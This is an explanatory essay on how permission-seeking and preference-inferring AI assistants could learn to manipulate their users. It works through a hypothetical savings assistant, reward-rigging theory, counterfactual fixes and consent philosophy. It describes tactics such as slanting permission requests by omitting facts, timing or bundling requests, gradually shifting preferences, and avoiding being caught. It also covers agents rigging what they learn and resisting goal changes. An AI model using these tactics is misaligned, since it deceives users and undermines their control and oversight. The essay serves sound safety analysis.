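# Manipulation risk in AI that asks for permission and AI that infers preferences

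## Two assistant designs and what counts as manipulation

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person by taking actions such as sending messages, editing files, buying things and moving money. Its developers must decide how it will find out whether the person wants a given action. A *permission-seeking agent* may take certain actions only after a person has explicitly allowed them. A *preference-inferring agent* acts on its own estimate of what a person wants, based on the person's words, choices and behaviour.

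An agent that asks for permission depends on the person's approval to succeed, while one that infers preferences depends on what the person wants. An agent that talks with people can influence both, so training may teach it to steer them toward approving or wanting whatever makes its work easiest. The designs differ in which of the two the agent would influence, and perhaps in how easily anyone would notice.

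### Ana's savings assistant

Suppose Ana uses an assistant to manage her savings. Over a year, they exchange 500 messages about rent, a holiday she is planning, and her worries over prices. The assistant also takes 20 actions that move her money, such as shifting $300 from her current account to a deposit or selling part of a fund to pay off a credit card.

Version P of this assistant is a permission-seeking agent. Before each of the 20 actions, it sends Ana a request with the amount and destination of the transfer, and it acts only if she agrees. If she refuses or does not reply, the money stays where it is. The other messages can be about anything, but nothing she writes in them authorizes a transfer.

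Version I is a preference-inferring agent. It keeps an estimate of Ana's wishes (how much cash she likes to keep at hand, how large a loss she could bear, whether the holiday matters more to her than the card debt) and revises it after every message. When the estimate favours a transfer strongly enough, the assistant makes it, and Ana sees it in her account afterwards. If she complains, the assistant treats the complaint as more evidence about her wishes.

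Each yes in version P is a *grant*, a person's permission for the agent to do something. A grant can be narrow. If Ana agrees that the assistant may move $300 this Friday, the permission ends on Friday. A *standing grant* covers a class of future actions, so the agent doesn't have to ask again. For example, Ana might agree that the assistant may move up to $300 into savings whenever her balance passes $2,000. If that covered 12 of the year's 20 actions, the assistant would send nine requests instead of 20, one for the standing grant and eight for the remaining actions. Version P in its pure form has no standing grants.

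### Products that mix the two

Commercial assistants seldom match either version exactly. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes the controls on a browser extension that lets Claude, Anthropic's language model, work on web pages for a user. On some sites the extension needs approval for every action. The user can choose "Allow this action", which is a grant in the sense above, or "Always allow actions on this site", which is a standing grant, although Claude still asks before it downloads a file or enters sensitive information. In an intermediate form, available in one version of the extension, Claude drafts a plan that names the websites it will use, then acts independently within those limits once the user approves. Another mode, the default in one of the extension's panels, drops most of the requests. Claude checks each action for safety, blocks what it judges unsafe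 and asks the user only when needed. This mode moves decisions from the user to the system, but it is not preference inference, because the check looks for dangers such as data theft and does not estimate what the user would like.

Among payment products on sale, the closest to version P is a feature that OpenAI announced on 13 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), it requires a security check for every purchase that an agent makes. The user sees the merchant, items, total and card before confirming, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet* reports, and each authorization creates a record of the purchase. OpenAI plans to let users delegate routine purchases later by setting rules on spending limits, product categories and time periods, which would be standing grants with bounds. In June, Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure*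 (2026) described a similar arrangement in which users would set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements.

The same company's products also include the other design. Gulf News' *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to manage your money and bank accounts* reports that ChatGPT's personal finance feature, launched in May 2026, reads a user's balances, transactions and debts and keeps financial "memories", but cannot execute transactions. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and states that they are separate from the controls on memory and personalization. A user may therefore require ChatGPT to ask before it acts while it keeps learning about her from what she writes. Such an assistant infers what to propose and then asks for permission to do it.

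*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) combines the two designs more closely. The paper presents a system that predicts a user's permission decisions, and it recommends asking the user directly when the prediction has low confidence or proves wrong. Such a system would skip the request for any transfer that Ana would almost certainly approve and ask her about the doubtful ones. The number of requests would then depend on the system's confidence in its predictions about her.

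### Four criteria

People disagree about what counts as manipulation, even between humans. The fullest treatment of manipulation by machines is *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which considers manipulation that a system might learn without any designer intending it. The paper draws four criteria from the philosophical and technical literature: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. It presents these as axes along which definitions vary, and points out difficulties in drawing a sharp line with any of them.

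*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) separates cases where an agent steers the person it works with from cases where people use agents to manipulate others, attackers hijack an agent, or commercial parties such as advertisers shape its behaviour through contracts and default settings. Ana's case is of the first kind.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has an *incentive* for a behaviour when that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. They find incentives using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with nodes for the agent's decisions, the relevant variables in its environment, and its utility, the quantity that training maximizes. The agent has an incentive to control a variable X if a path leads from its decisions to its utility through X. Both versions of Ana's assistant have such a path through Ana. In version P, the wording of a request affects her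 answer, which affects whether a transfer is completed. In version I, any message can affect what she comes to want or how she expresses it, which affects the estimate and, through it, the assistant's score.

*Intent* is meant to separate a habit from an accident. A system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. The term does not imply that the system has a mind or is morally responsible, and responsibility stays with the designers. There is no agreed way to measure intent. One proposal that Carroll and colleagues discuss, by Ashton, requires that the system had alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another, by Kenton and colleagues, roughly defines an agent as a system that would change its behaviour if the same actions began to have different effects.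 This suggests an experiment with Ana's assistant. Suppose that warnings about losses have been winning her agreement, and that she stops reacting to them. If the assistant switches to another appeal that does move her, it seems to be planning to get her agreement, whereas if it keeps mentioning losses, it may simply have a pessimistic style.

The third criterion, *covertness*, is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, where the person knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it, and from coercion, where she knows but does not assent. Manipulation does not require falsehood. Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can do it by telling him about real recent crashes. Similarly, version P might ask Ana to sell a fund, tell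 her truthfully that it fell 4 per cent last month, and leave out that it rose 11 per cent over the year. She would not know that the assistant picked the figure for its effect. Asking her afterwards whether she was aware of the influence may not settle the matter, since people can be wrong about how a system works and the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

*Harm* is the criterion that depends most on values. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition by Richens and colleagues, which says that an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. Applying this definition requires a baseline for comparison, which is hard to choose. Ana's wishes in January are a poor baseline for judging her wishes in December, because people change by themselves and many changes that a system causes are good, as when a news service keeps its reader informed.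 Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate how a person's preferences would have shifted without the system. To do so, they must decide whether that means no assistant at all, a competitor's assistant, or a duller one.

Whether influence counts as manipulation also depends on whose interest it serves. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* gives the example of an agent that tells someone to stand up. The instruction may support that person if her vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative if its main purpose is to satisfy an insurer's requirements. Similarly, the assistant could advise Ana to build up a deposit because she has no emergency reserve or because the bank behind the assistant wants deposits, and the wording could be identical in both cases.

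*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how far assistants support human agency. In one part, a simulated user holds a highly unconventional value, such as a fondness for palindromic numbers, and faces a choice between it and a conventional benefit like money. An assistant loses marks if it steers the user towards the money. By that standard, a savings assistant could wrong Ana while making her richer. A separate part scores whether an assistant asks clarifying questions, so an assistant could do well on that part and still do badly at leaving people's values alone.

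On the strictest definition, the assistant manipulates Ana when its training rewards influencing her in some way, it reliably tries to do so, she is unaware of this influence, and the influence leaves her worse off by a standard she would accept. Looser definitions drop one or more of these conditions.

### Pressure and act

The first criterion differs in kind from the other three. One can often tell whether an incentive exists from how developers built and trained the system, before it has interacted with anyone, but whether it manipulated somebody depends on what happened. *Manipulation pressure* is a name for this incentive, meaning how much an agent's objective rewards it for influencing a person in ways the person would reject.

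Suppose the developer of version P awards one point for each completed transfer. Suppose also that plain requests, of a kind Ana would endorse if she saw how the assistant composed them, would get her to agree to 16 of the 20 transfers, and that the most effective requests, fair or unfair, would get her to agree to all 20. The assistant can then gain four points a year through influence she would reject. If it could not influence her at all, it would gain no points this way. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, while one whose outputs barely affect them will likely have none.

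According to Carroll and colleagues, a system may fail to pursue an incentive to manipulate because it has too little data, training or capacity, or because training settled on a decent strategy and never found the manipulative one. A system can also manipulate without such an incentive. Language models learn from novels and internet text in which people manipulate one another, and may reproduce the pattern even if no reward favours it. For that reason, Carroll and colleagues object to inferring incentives from the objective alone and would examine the whole training setup. Knowing whether version P's objective rewards slanted requests is therefore not enough to tell whether the assistant ever sent one.

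The pressure an objective creates also depends on its *optimization horizon*, the number of future steps that count in what the agent is trained or built to maximize. With a horizon of H steps, an agent at step t chooses its action to maximize r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+H), where r is the reward at each step. If H is zero, version P can gain only from the wording of the request it is sending now. If H covers the whole year, a remark in March that makes Ana more anxious about losses can increase version P's reward from a request in October. A long horizon likewise gives version I a reason to shift her wishes, over hundreds of messages, towards ones that are simpler to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender system, which cannot addict a user in a single step but could try to shift them gradually over many steps.

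### The claim about where the pressure falls

Concern that an AI might manipulate its own user is older than today's assistants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI safety, described the problem in notes on Arbital, a reference site, about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AGI that carries out limited orders and can potentially query its user before and during a task, if it recognizes that a situation is ambiguous. In *User manipulation*, Yudkowsky argues that even an AI that has learned to take instructions will by default predict greater success when it receives easier ones. Yudkowsky (2016), in *User maximization*, traces this to formulas in which the user's instructions are among the things the AI can alter to raise its score.

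In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a model of human preferences to people's judgements of a system's outputs, then train the system to score well on that model. Carroll and colleagues observe that, without constraints, such a system likely has an incentive to win its human judges' approval by any means possible. They also reproduce a diagram, adapted from Evans and Kasirzadeh's work on recommender systems, in which a system that maximizes its total reward has an incentive to influence the user's future states. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the possibility that a language model that learns one person's preferences could gradually shift them in commercially or politically valuable directions through prolonged interaction.

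The user enters the objective of an agent that asks for permission at a different point than the objective of one that infers preferences. Manipulation pressure is *localized* when it falls on a few identifiable events, such as requests for permission, and *diffuse* when it is spread thinly over all interaction. The strongest version of the argument for asking is that it localizes the pressure while inferring diffuses it, which makes asking safer even when both objectives reward manipulation equally. Yudkowsky's two notes on users do not compare the two designs.

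In Ana's case, suppose each version can earn four points of reward a year from unwelcome influence. Version P can earn them only through her answers to 20 requests, which comes to 0.2 points per request, and the date, text and reply for each request are on file. A suspicious reviewer knows which 20 messages to read, and Ana knows when to be on her guard. Version I can earn its four points anywhere in 500 messages, at an average of 0.008 points each, one twenty-fifth as much. No single message has to contain anything Ana or a reviewer would object to, and no log entry marks when her wishes changed. The transfers look faultless because they match what she wants by the time they occur.

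The argument depends on several assumptions. Influencing Ana must benefit the assistant mainly through her answers, so that version P gains little from preparing her in the other 480 messages. Version P must also keep asking, and its requests must stay narrow. A reviewer must be able to tell which of the 20 requests are slanted and which are fair, and the small effects in version I must add up over the year instead of cancelling out. The argument also doesn't settle the total amount of pressure. The four points were an assumption, and an agent that cannot act without a yes may have more to gain from getting one.

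## When the agent can steer the answer it learns from

In both versions, Ana's assistant can influence the answers from which it learns what will count as success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses this situation, in which an agent learns its goal from people while already pursuing it. The analysis applies to both designs because it does not depend on whether the agent learns by asking or by watching.

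### Learning a goal and choosing one

The agent interacts with the world for n rounds. In each round it takes an action a and receives an observation o, and the full record a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ is a *history*, h. The agent's *policy*, π, is its rule for choosing the next action. The *environment*, μ, determines what the agent observes in response. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it starts with a *prior*, ξ, which gives each possible environment a probability. A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to every complete history, so it represents one goal the agent might have.

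A *reward-learning process*, ρ, is a probability distribution over reward functions given the complete history, P(R | h, ρ). This definition includes processes that few people would call learning. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduced the paper, gives the example of an agent that will have one goal if a coin lying on a rock shows heads and another if it shows tails. The agent can look at the coin, or pick it up and set it to heads. Its last observation settles its goal in both cases, and the formula for ρ is the same, although only looking at the coin is learning.

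Armstrong and colleagues propose two conditions that separate the cases. A process is *uninfluenceable* if its result depends only on facts that the agent cannot change. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives each environment its own probabilities over reward functions, such that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ).

The history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

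The weaker condition allows the agent to affect what it learns, but not to push the expected result in any direction. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. (The average of two reward functions pays the average of what each would pay.) A process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history g, the sum

Σ_h P(h | g, π, ξ) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*. Honest inquiry has this property. Someone who is about to look at a coin cannot expect, before looking, that the look will make heads more likely. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging over everything the agent might observe gives back its present probabilities for the environments, whatever it plans to do.

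### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate both conditions with a child who cannot decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor. The child can ask either the mother or the father, and treats the answer as final. Banking is the easier career to succeed in, so the child's reward is 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Each parent could give either answer, which makes four possible environments. Which conditions the learning process meets depends on how likely the child thinks each environment is.

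| The child's prior | Expected reward from asking the mother | Expected reward from asking the father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and both answers are equally likely | ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| The parents' answers are independent, each equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

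If the parents agree, the right career is already settled when the child asks, and either parent will reveal it. Under the third prior, the child picks a career by picking which parent to ask. It learns nothing from the answer because it already knew what each parent would say.

The middle case has the same expected rewards as the first, but no rule η can reproduce it. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who asks the mother and hears "banker" becomes certain of banking while this environment is still possible, so η must assign banking to it. Likewise, a child who asks the father and hears "doctor" becomes certain of medicine, so η must assign medicine to the same environment, but it cannot assign both. In that environment the child's career depends on whom it asks, and the process is unriggable only because the child doesn't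 know it is in that environment.

A later post, *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, shows how easily that ignorance can be lost. Suppose the child can read the mother's diary before asking either parent. If the diary shows that she will say "banker", the child asks her and gets 10. If it shows that she will say "doctor", the child asks the father instead and expects 5.5. Reading the diary raises the expected reward from 5.5 to 7.75, and the whole gain comes from choosing whom to ask based on the likely answer. If the parents agree, the diary reveals the father's answer too, and the expected reward stays at 5.5.

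Rigging can also make an agent do worse by every goal it might end up with. Suppose the child loses 1 point for asking the mother, whichever career it takes up. Asking the father would then be better by both the banker's reward function (10 against 9) and the doctor's (1 against 0). Under the third prior the child still asks the mother, because 9 as a banker beats 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes its expected reward never makes this kind of sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that, for every riggable process, the reward functions it learns can be replaced with others, keeping its structure, so that the agent does make such a sacrifice.

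### Losing at chess on purpose

An unriggable process can still reward manipulation, because unriggability restricts only averages. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white, with a reward for a white win, or black, with the opposite reward. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two rewards but not the two sides. Either way, the probability that it will have the reward for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But if the agent swaps the rewards, it is rewarded when its own side loses, and it can score close to 1 by playing badly. Without the swap, it would have to try to win, which might score about one half on average against an equal opponent.

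The same gap appears when an agent is uncertain between two goals. An early post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, attributes the problem to agents that randomize their preferences as a kind of artificial learning when the real learning is slow or incomplete. Suppose an assistant scores 10 if its plan matches what its user finally wants and 0 otherwise, and the user is wavering between two plans. While she wavers, the assistant can expect 5. If it gets her to settle on either one, it can expect 10. The assistant has no reason to favour either plan, so the process may be unriggable, but it has a strong reason to hurry her decision.

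Armstrong and colleagues also prove that the two conditions are nearly equivalent. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the agent the same probabilities for its observations and the same average reward function after every history, so the same behaviour is optimal under both. For the child with independent parents, one such process assigns the reward function 1½ × banker − ½ × doctor, worth 14.5 points, to the environment where both parents say "banker". It assigns the reverse mixture, worth −3.5, where both say "doctor", and an even mixture, worth 5.5, where they disagree. If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in the first environment or in one where the parents disagree, so the expected reward is 10, the average of 14.5 and 5.5.

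Nobody would choose these mixtures as goals for a child. The theorem guarantees that some set of fixed facts would produce the same behaviour, but those facts can be bizarre. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* gives a more intuitive equivalent, in which a ghost with firm views on careers possesses whichever parent the child asks. Both parents then give the ghost's answer, so the child cannot get a different one by choosing whom to ask, even after reading the ghost's diary. The theorem's practical lesson is therefore limited, because an unriggable process is safe against new information only if the answers have a common cause, such as the ghost or an agreement between the parents.

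### Learning what the answer would have been

Armstrong and colleagues also present a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. In their example, an agent that must maximize whatever reward someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago cannot change the answer, but one that must maximize whatever reward will be in the envelope in an hour can write the message itself. If the agent must instead maximize the reward that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

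To apply this idea, the designer picks a default policy π, which the agent does not optimize. For each environment μ, the new process gives a reward function the probability that the old process would have given it, had the agent followed the default:

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's real actions do not appear in this formula, so they can only provide evidence about μ.

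The paper tests the method in a gridworld, a small simulated grid of squares. The agent starts with the father one square to its west and the mother two squares to its east. Money lies directly to the north and a stethoscope directly to the south. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 per turn. An agent that asks neither parent still considers the two functions equally likely. The researchers trained a standard agent and a counterfactual one 1,000 times in each setting. The default policy walks to the mother, so for the counterfactual agent the correct career is always the one she would name.

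| The parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Its reward as it calculates it | Its reward if the mother is right | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Ask nobody and take the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Ask the father, who is nearer, and follow his answer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
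| Always the same | Ask the father and follow his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four turns getting an answer it could already predict, because only hearing the answer counts. The worst result is in the second row, where the agent never asks because it can predict that either parent would say "doctor" and that this answer would reduce its reward. It collects half of a banker's reward for work that neither parent wanted it to do.

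These experiments illustrate the theory and are too small to be evidence about assistants like Ana's. The agents had 36 possible states, and their beliefs about the parents were correct by construction. The figures in the fourth column also depend on the researchers' choice to take the mother's word as the standard. If the default policy had gone to the father, the standard agent in the third row would also have scored 5.2 by the true measure, so the quality of a counterfactual process depends on its default.

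*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the counterfactual method with direct learning. A direct learner treats the user's intended goal as a hidden fact and everything the user provides as evidence about it. It needs a model of how likely each piece of evidence is, given each possible goal. Because it never observes the goal, it cannot learn this model from its own data, so the designer must supply it. One common model assumes that the user pursues her goal more or less rationally, which may be false once the agent has interfered with her. The counterfactual method avoids this problem if the agent can learn how the user sets goals and she would set them the same way with the agent following the default.

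Both methods leave the agent some reason to influence the user. Everitt and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, a direct learner's only remaining incentive regarding the user's data is to make it more informative, and they prove a similar result for the counterfactual method. More information is often good, but they note that an agent could get it by forcefully interrogating the user. One assumption is that the data has effects only through the agent's choices. Ana's replies violate this assumption because she remembers what she told the assistant and acts on it herself.

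*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies counterfactual scoring to an agent's willingness to accept a change of goal. It scores each action by the value the action would have had if the agent had rejected updates to its goal, and adds a small bonus δ if the agent accepts them. The agent looks only one step ahead, at this score. Because the value is calculated as if no update happens, the agent gains nothing from avoiding one, and δ tips it towards accepting. An equivalent assistant for Ana would have nothing to gain from stopping her from changing her instructions. This score also depends on an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had rejected the updates.

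### Applying the conditions to Ana's assistant

In version I, the assistant's goal is its estimate of Ana's wishes. Suppose she wants either a plain deposit or a mixed portfolio, and the assistant thinks each equally likely. Satisfying the first wish earns it 10 points and satisfying the second earns it 1. It can ask whether she is tired of worrying about markets, in which case she favours the deposit 80 per cent of the time, or whether she wants her savings to keep up with prices, in which case she favours it 30 per cent of the time. If the assistant treats her answer as her true wish, it expects 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2 points from the first question and 3.7 from the second. The process is riggable, and the assistant will ask about worry because it expects more points from that question.

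A direct learner would allow for the wording. Suppose it knows that people who want the deposit favour it in answer to the first question 95 per cent of the time, and people who want the portfolio do so 65 per cent of the time. An answer favouring the deposit then raises its probability for the deposit only from 50 to about 59 per cent, and the opposite answer lowers it to 12.5 per cent. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average 50 per cent, so the question is worth 5.5 points, as is any other question whose effect the assistant understands. But if the assistant underestimates how strongly a question leads Ana, it will again gain from leading her.

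The protection also requires Ana's wishes to be settled before the conversation, which current theory often assumes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which a person knows her own preferences, an assistant sees only her actions, and both receive the same reward. It gives efficient learning methods that earn the pair at least about 63 per cent (1 − 1/e) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that becomes negligible per round as the game goes on. The person's preferences may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence is fixed before play begins. The paper also proves fundamental limits on learning to assist when earlier rounds can affect later preferences. Ana's wishes may well change because of what version I tells her.

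Version P is harder to classify. Its developer awarded one point for each completed transfer. That reward function is the same after every history, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but only because there is nothing to learn. The assistant still gains four points a year by slanting its requests. A reader's comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* raises the same problem with an agent whose fixed reward is the amount its human teacher smiles. The agent cannot influence its goal, but it has a major incentive to give the teacher drugs that cause smiling. The commenter thinks the mathematical route is probably a dead end unless further constraints protect the person's state of mind.

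One can also describe version P as learning its goal from each reply. If Ana says yes, the goal is to make the transfer, which earns a point, and if she says no, the goal is to leave the money alone, which earns nothing. On the earlier figures, Ana agrees to a fair request 80 per cent of the time and to the most effective request every time, so the expected result of the learning process depends on how the assistant asks. Under this description the process is riggable, although the assistant and its rewards are unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that one can rewrite any learning process as a single reward function with the same optimal behaviour, and that one can't tell from that function alone whether the process was riggable. Their conditions assess how an agent is supposed to learn, and an agent that meets them may still have reason to manipulate.

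### Creating a permission and reporting a preference

An example in *Rigging is a form of wireheading* comes closest to an agent that asks for permission. A bot controls access to the hidden parts of a forum and is rewarded for admitting users who have the right to enter, which it checks by whether they know a password. If the bot can only send users a fixed message asking for the password, this is harmless, because asking doesn't change who knows it. But if it can send any message it likes, it can rig the process by telling every user the password and then letting them all in.

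Restricting version P to a form that states the amount, the destination and the date would prevent slanted wording, but the process would still be riggable. Whether a user knows the password is settled before the bot asks, whereas Ana's permission does not exist until she gives it. If the assistant never sends the form, it will never have permission, and if it sends the form, it will have permission 80 per cent of the time. The expected result depends on the assistant's policy, so by the definition even a fair request rigs the process. Armstrong and colleagues observe that any process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, and giving permission is such a modification.

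When Ana agrees, she gives what Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, calls permissive consent. Philosophers debate what someone must do to give it and how informed, free and competent she must be. Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, uses the example of a borrowed car to describe its effect. By agreeing to lend the car, the owner releases the borrower from a duty not to take it, so taking it no longer wrongs her, or at least not in that way. A preference has no such effect. Even if the owner had been hoping that someone would take the car out, a stranger who drove off in it would still have taken it without her consent.

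Philosophers disagree about when the change happens. On the mental state view, Renzo explains, the owner consents when she inwardly waives her claim, and saying so merely informs the borrower. On the behavioural view, she consents only when she communicates the waiver or at least tries to. *Permissive consent* defends the behavioural view, arguing that nobody can complete an act of consent in the mind alone, so a person's yes does not merely report an act she has already performed. Some defenders of this view compare consent to promising, which requires communication, and their opponents compare it to abandoning property, which they say does not. Renzo finds both comparisons unhelpful because each assumes the answer it is meant to support.

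If the mental state view is right, there is a fact for an assistant to discover, and version P's request could simply reveal it, as looking at the coin does. But that fact would be a waiver, and version I estimates wishes. Version I would have to establish that Ana has given up her claim to decide on the transfer, rather than that she would be pleased with it. Version P's request may also prompt her to form the waiver, in which case the assistant has still helped bring about the fact it reports.

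On Renzo's own view, full consent requires that the giver has the right state of mind and that the receiver is sensitive to its presence. He imagines a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son takes money from his car, and who silently consents so that his son will not be a thief. Renzo counts this as consent, but a defective kind that leaves something owed, such as an apology or an explanation. Suppose that Ana had privately decided to let the assistant move $300, and that version I moved it because of a pattern in her spending. By this standard, she would have been owed at least an explanation, even though she had decided to allow the transfer.

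The counterfactual remedy would have version P act on the answer Ana would have given to a neutral request, or version I on the wishes she would have had without its influence. For version P, this replaces her consent with hypothetical consent, and a familiar objection is that an agreement nobody made does not bind anybody. Enoch, in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, replies that the objection fails in some cases. He separates two concerns within autonomy. Sovereignty is roughly having the say over one's own affairs, and nonalienation is roughly living in keeping with what one cares about. An estimate of what Ana would have agreed to may serve nonalienation, as when a doctor treats an unconscious patient. But it is a poor substitute when Ana is awake and the assistant could ask her, because a permission-seeking agent is meant to leave the decision with her.

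Version P could make better use of the counterfactual as a check on a yes that Ana has actually given. The assistant would act only if she agreed and its model predicted that she would also have agreed to a neutral request. As long as the prediction was sound, the assistant would gain nothing from slanted wording, and Ana could still refuse. The check doesn't settle which request is neutral. Suppose Ana agrees to sell her fund when the request mentions only last month's loss, but refuses when it also mentions the year's gain. The formal conditions treat both requests alike, as actions that change her answer. The fuller request is preferable because it gives her more of what she needs to decide, but neither condition measures that.

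## Influence concentrated on the request for permission

Version P benefits from mentioning last month's loss and leaving out the year's gain only if Ana's answer affects its score. Yudkowsky calls the general problem *user maximization*. He says that if a designer tells an AI to maximize a quantity X, and X includes an interaction with the user, the designer has also told it to optimize the user.

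His example is an AI that chooses its policy, p, to maximize the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If u stands for the instruction the user gives, that probability is

P(success | p) = Σ_u P(u | p) · P(success | u, p).

The AI's policy affects both which instruction the user gives and how well the AI carries it out. Suppose the AI succeeds at an easy instruction 95 per cent of the time and at a hard one 50 per cent of the time. Left alone, the user chooses the easy one 40 per cent of the time, so the AI succeeds 68 per cent of the time. If the AI gets the user to choose the easy one 80 per cent of the time, it succeeds 86 per cent of the time without having become better at either task.

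If the instruction u is instead a constant outside the formula, the AI maximizes P(success | u, p) for that one u, and can raise its score only by doing the work better. The problem can arise even if the AI has no goal about people. In his note on user manipulation, Yudkowsky mentions an AI that wants to improve itself and, by default, also wants its programmers not to interfere.

### Why a permission rule leaves the answer inside

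Version P may not move money without a yes from Ana, but this rule only restricts what the assistant does once it has her answer. Before then, it can still influence her answer, and a yes lets it earn a point that a no does not. After she answers, her answer is fixed, and the assistant can at most carry out the transfer well. The pressure to influence her therefore falls on the request and whatever comes before it.

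A developer could try to make the assistant's score independent of Ana's answer by rewarding a refusal as much as a completed transfer. If a completed transfer scores g and a refusal scores r, raising the probability of a yes by Δ raises the expected score by Δ × (g − r), which is zero when g and r are equal. But then the assistant would gain nothing by proposing transfers that Ana wants rather than ones she doesn't.

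Scoring only the transfers Ana approves doesn't work either. Suppose the assistant scores 9 for its work on a simple deposit and 5 on a complicated sale, and the developer averages the scores of approved transfers. The average is 7 if she approves both and 9 if she approves only the deposit, so the assistant now gains by getting her to refuse the sale.

### How much a yes is worth

In the simplest model of a request, the agent's expected reward is p × G, where p is the probability of approval and G is what the agent gains if the person approves. If G is 10, raising p from 0.90 to 0.97 adds 0.7 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.30 to 0.60 adds 3.

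A probability of 0.90 means odds of nine to one in favour of a yes. Both changes multiply the odds by about 3.5, so a stronger push does not explain the difference. The table applies the same push to four requests, each with a gain of 10.

| Chance of a yes to a plain request | Chance after the push | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.7 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.07 |

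The agent gains little from pushing when the person has almost made up her mind either way. The pressure is greatest on requests she is undecided about, and for a push of this strength it peaks when the chance of a yes starts at about 35 per cent. It also grows with the stakes. If the gain were 50 instead of 10, the push from 0.90 to 0.97 would add 3.5 to the agent's expected gain, so a large transfer that Ana would probably approve can carry more pressure than a small one she doubts.

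Ana would have agreed to 16 of Version P's 20 requests anyway, so all four of its points come from the four she would have refused. A reviewer who could identify those four would have much less to read. The assistant also has a reason to identify them, because slanting any other request gains it nothing.

Slanting a request can also hurt the agent. Suppose it adds 3 points, but if Ana found out, she would become warier and approve the next 30 requests 10 percentage points less often. If each approval is worth 10 points, the agent would lose 30 points, so slanting is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 10 per cent. An agent with an optimization horizon of zero ignores this loss. A long horizon gives version P a reason to prepare Ana for later requests, but also a reason to keep her trust, or at least to avoid being caught.

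### Ways to shape an answer

An agent can influence the answer through how it words its request, including which facts it mentions and how much it emphasizes each one. It can also choose when to ask. It can bundle several actions into one request, so that a person who wants most of them also approves the rest. If several people have the authority to approve, as in a company, the agent may be able to choose whom to ask.

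Some of these effects occur even when nobody intends to mislead the user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents that work on users' files and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. Such prompts show the command that the agent wants to run but not what it would do to the files, and a short command can run a script with anything in it, so the user has little basis for deciding whether to approve it.

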